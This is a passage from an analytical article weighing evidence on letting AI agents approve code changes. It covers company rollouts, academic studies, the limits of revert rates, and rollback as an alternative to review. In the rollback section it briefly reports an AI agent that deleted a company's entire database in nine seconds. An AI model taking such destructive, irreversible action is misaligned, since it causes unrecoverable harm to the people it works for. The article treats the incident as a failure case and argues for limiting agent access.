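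The two ranges overlap, so skipping review may have made reverts slightly more or less common, or had no effect. If it had no effect, chance alone would put both reverts in the reviewed group about 19% of the time. Vercel's conclusion that skipping review "made no measurable difference" is accurate, but an experiment of this size could only have detected a large difference. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in reverts from 0.4% to 0.8%, Vercel would need roughly 6,000 changes in each group. At its current pace, Vercel would take about six months to collect that many unreviewed changes.

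Engineers chose which changes a colleague would review, so the reviewed changes may have been riskier to begin with. If they were, review could have helped even though revert rates were similar.

The speed results are clearer. Average time to merge fell from 29 hours to 10.9 across the whole repository, so the drop doesn't depend on which changes skipped review. Large high-risk changes got their first human review after 9 hours instead of 24.7, which supports one of the main arguments for letting agents approve changes, that it frees people to review the ones that need it.

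Those reviews may also have got better, but this is less certain. Reviewers raised security concerns on 27.2% of high-risk changes, up from 6.3%. Vercel credits the lighter workload, but by then its agent was also posting a warning on each of these changes, and the warning alone could have prompted more security comments. The share of high-risk changes that reviewers approved with little scrutiny fell only slightly, from 12.4% to 11.9%.

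### Intercom, Customer.io and Ona

Intercom reports that developers reverted 0.53% of AI-written backend changes and 5.39% of human-written ones, a tenfold difference. For frontend changes, the rates were 0.22% and 2%.

Intercom presents this comparison as evidence for its automated review, but it compares changes by who wrote them, agents or humans, rather than by who reviewed them. Agents drive over 93% of Intercom's pull requests, while only about 19% get automatic approval, so people must have approved most of the agents' changes. The few pull requests that humans still write are probably unusual, such as urgent repairs or problems the agents couldn't solve. The revert rate for these human-written pull requests is 5.39%, about three times Vercel's baseline.

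A report by CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, points the opposite way. It found about 1.7 times as many issues in AI-written pull requests as in human-written ones (cited in Rousseau, 2026, *Stop trying to review AI's code faster*). Neither result shows whether an agent can replace a human reviewer.

At Customer.io, over 500 approvals led to no production incidents. At Meta's early rate of 1 incident in 600 changes, 500 ordinary changes would have a 43% chance of causing no incidents, and the changes approved at Customer.io were among the easier ones. The speed comparison is also uneven, because the 3.5 hours is the median for all changes before the rollout, while the 33 minutes covers only changes the agent approved. High-risk changes sent to people took about a day.

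Ona's results cover only speed. The share of pull requests approved within ten minutes rose from 13% to 73%, and the median lead time, roughly how long a change takes from start to finish, fell from 4.1 hours to 1.1. Merged changes more than tripled, while contributors rose only from 39 to 43. Some of the increase in merged changes may come from engineers splitting their work into smaller pull requests. Stark gives no revert or incident figures, so readers can't tell whether the extra changes were as sound as the earlier ones.

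### Two studies by outside researchers

He and colleagues had access to a company's internal records, but no employee took part in their analysis. They followed 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026, which included the order to double output. For each developer, they compared monthly pull requests before and after the person first used AI tools. To avoid counting company-wide trends as an effect of AI, they subtracted the change over the same months among developers whose AI use hadn't changed.

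A developer's output rose by about 12% when they started using AI, and by April 2026 it was about 1.5 times what it would have been without AI. Over the same period, the share of pull requests on which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%, while the share approved without comment stayed around half.

Despite this, the share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly. He and colleagues also checked whether AI-written changes needed repair more often. Within a week of merging an AI-written change, authors were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than after other changes. But they were also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature, so they seem to have been busier overall.

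This is useful evidence against a sudden collapse in quality when AI takes over much of the reviewing. It doesn't isolate the effect of the reviewing agents, though, because automated review reached all the developers at about the same time, which left no comparison group without it.

The study's results are less encouraging than Vercel's for changes that people still review. Among pull requests with a human comment, the slowest tenth took at least 63 hours before the backlog grew, 114 at the worst point and about 73 in 2026. The company's overall figure improved mainly because more changes bypassed human reviewers.

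He et al. don't name the company, but it sells customer-support software, and its chief technology officer set out in 2025 to double output within a year. Both are also true of Intercom. The two may be the same company, so it's safer not to count them as separate evidence.

In *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?*, Xu, Medappa and Tunc (2026) compared 689 open-source maintainers who began to get reviews from GitHub's Copilot with 1,902 who didn't. The data covered about 975,000 pull requests from March 2024 to February 2026. Copilot couldn't give approvals that counted during this period, so a human still made every decision to merge.

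After Copilot arrived, the maintainers handled about 10% more pull requests, with 14% more review comments on each. Pull requests from people jumped in the first month and later fell below the comparison group's level, while those from bots kept rising. Most of these bots followed fixed rules instead of using a language model.

Copilot's reviews were associated with slightly faster merging of human-written pull requests and slower merging of bot-written ones. At any given moment, an open human-written pull request was about 4% more likely to merge if Copilot had reviewed it, while a bot-written one was 21.5% less likely.

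Maintainers chose whether to use Copilot, and some may have adopted it because their projects were getting busier, which would exaggerate its effect on their workload. The result still makes sense, because a reviewer that only comments gives people more to read and leaves them with the same decisions. An agent that approves changes can remove some of those decisions, but it may also lead people to submit more changes, judging by Ona's figures.

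### What revert rates miss

A revert happens only if somebody notices a problem, traces it to a change and decides that undoing the change is best. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that developers sometimes fix a fault without declaring an incident, and that some reverts are only precautions.

A faster agent could also lower the revert rate without making the code better. When approval took nearly three hours at Ona, reverting was probably the quickest way to remove a bug. With approval in four minutes, a developer can fix the bug almost as quickly as reverting the change, and the fix doesn't count as a revert.

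Smaller pull requests have a similar effect. If developers split 100 pull requests into 300 and the same two faults lead to two reverts, the revert rate falls from 2% to 0.7%. This can't explain He and colleagues' results, because the median pull request in their study grew from 35 lines to 61.

Some damage builds up too slowly to prompt a revert. GitHub cites a January 2026 study, *More Code, Less Reuse*, which found that, per change, agent-written code adds more redundancy and technical debt (work that a shortcut leaves for later) than human-written code. Suppose an agent writes a tenth copy of a function that calculates sales tax, and another agent approves it. The copy works, so nobody reverts it. When the tax rules change, somebody has to find and correct all ten copies. If they miss one, people may blame the resulting incident on the later change.

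Security flaws can stay hidden just as long. Xu and colleagues cite research by Schreiber and Tippe showing that AI-generated code can pass its functional tests and still contain such flaws. A missing permission check causes no incident until someone exploits it, perhaps years after the code was approved. None of the deployments has run long enough to show how many of these flaws its agent let through.

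Revert rates also don't measure how well people understand the code. Adams and colleagues consider the loss of shared knowledge acceptable for now, because RADAR's changes differ from the ones people usually review. They mention a network analysis that supports this, but give no figures from it. They expect the loss could become less acceptable as RADAR approves more changes.

He et al. recommend monitoring which code people no longer review. A company could list the files where nobody except the author has read a change in the past six months, then compare how long it takes to repair failures there and elsewhere. Longer repairs in the unread files would be a sign of trouble that the revert rate doesn't capture. To detect slow decay, the company could have experts examine a sample of agent-approved code after a year, including how much of it duplicates existing code.

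### Rollback instead of review

Rousseau, a co-founder of Rootly, thinks companies should put less effort into reviewing code faster and more into undoing bad changes quickly. He describes an agent that changed the wrong flag in the wrong system while helping Rootly move its feature flags from one system to another. This broke a feature for hours, though only on a test version of the product. The code was correct and the tests passed, so Rousseau believes no code review would have caught the mistake.

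Rootly therefore releases most large features switched off. InfoQ's *Rootly Drops Small PR Rule as Agentic AI Changes Code Review Economics* (2026) explains that the company turns each one on for its own team first, then a handful of customers, then 10% of all customers and finally everyone. Every pull request must include steps for undoing it safely, including any repairs to data. The person who instructed the agent has to write the reasons for the change, because the agent doesn't have the business context. Rousseau also wants software to detect failures and roll changes back without waiting for a person to decide.

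Some arithmetic supports this approach. For a fault that does steady damage until somebody removes it,

expected damage = chance of a fault × damage per hour × hours until it is undone.

Review reduces the number of faults that are released, and rollback reduces how long each one lasts. Suppose damage is proportional to a fault's duration, and a company usually takes four hours to find and undo a fault. A reviewer who catches half of all faults halves the expected damage, but a system that rolls them back within ten minutes cuts it by 96%.

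This works only if the fault can be detected quickly and undone. At Customer.io, the agent stopped a change that would have sent users' names and email addresses to an outside service. If that change had gone live, it wouldn't have set off an alarm, and a rollback wouldn't have retrieved the data. The tenth copy of the tax function and the missing permission check wouldn't have set off an alarm either.

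Rare faults can also go unnoticed during a gradual release. Suppose a bug makes 1 payment in 1,000 fail, and the 10% of customers who have the new version make 1,000 payments a day. The bug causes about one extra failure a day, which the company could easily blame on an expired card.

Rollback helps least with agents that run commands. Rousseau's list of failures includes an agent that deleted the database of a company called PocketOS in nine seconds. Automatic rollback would probably have been too slow, and it couldn't have restored the data. Backups might have restored it, but limiting the agent's access, which Rousseau also recommends, or checking the command before it ran would have been better protection.

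There is little evidence yet that rollback can replace review. Rousseau writes, "I won't claim it works yet", and Rootly has a commercial interest in the idea because it sells software for managing incidents. He points to Intercom, where downtime from faulty code changes fell by 35% while the number of releases doubled, and attributes this to Intercom's ability to catch problems quickly in production. Intercom cites the same figure in its case for AI approval. It changed both its reviewing and its releases during that time, so it is unclear which change caused the fall in downtime.

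A company can let an agent approve changes that are easy to detect and undo, and keep human review for the rest. Vercel partly does this by treating code behind a switched-off feature flag as low-risk. But the code becomes risky when somebody turns the flag on, which may take only a one-line change. If the agent can approve that change too, the feature could reach every customer without any human review. The rules should therefore treat turning on a flag as seriously as the code behind it.
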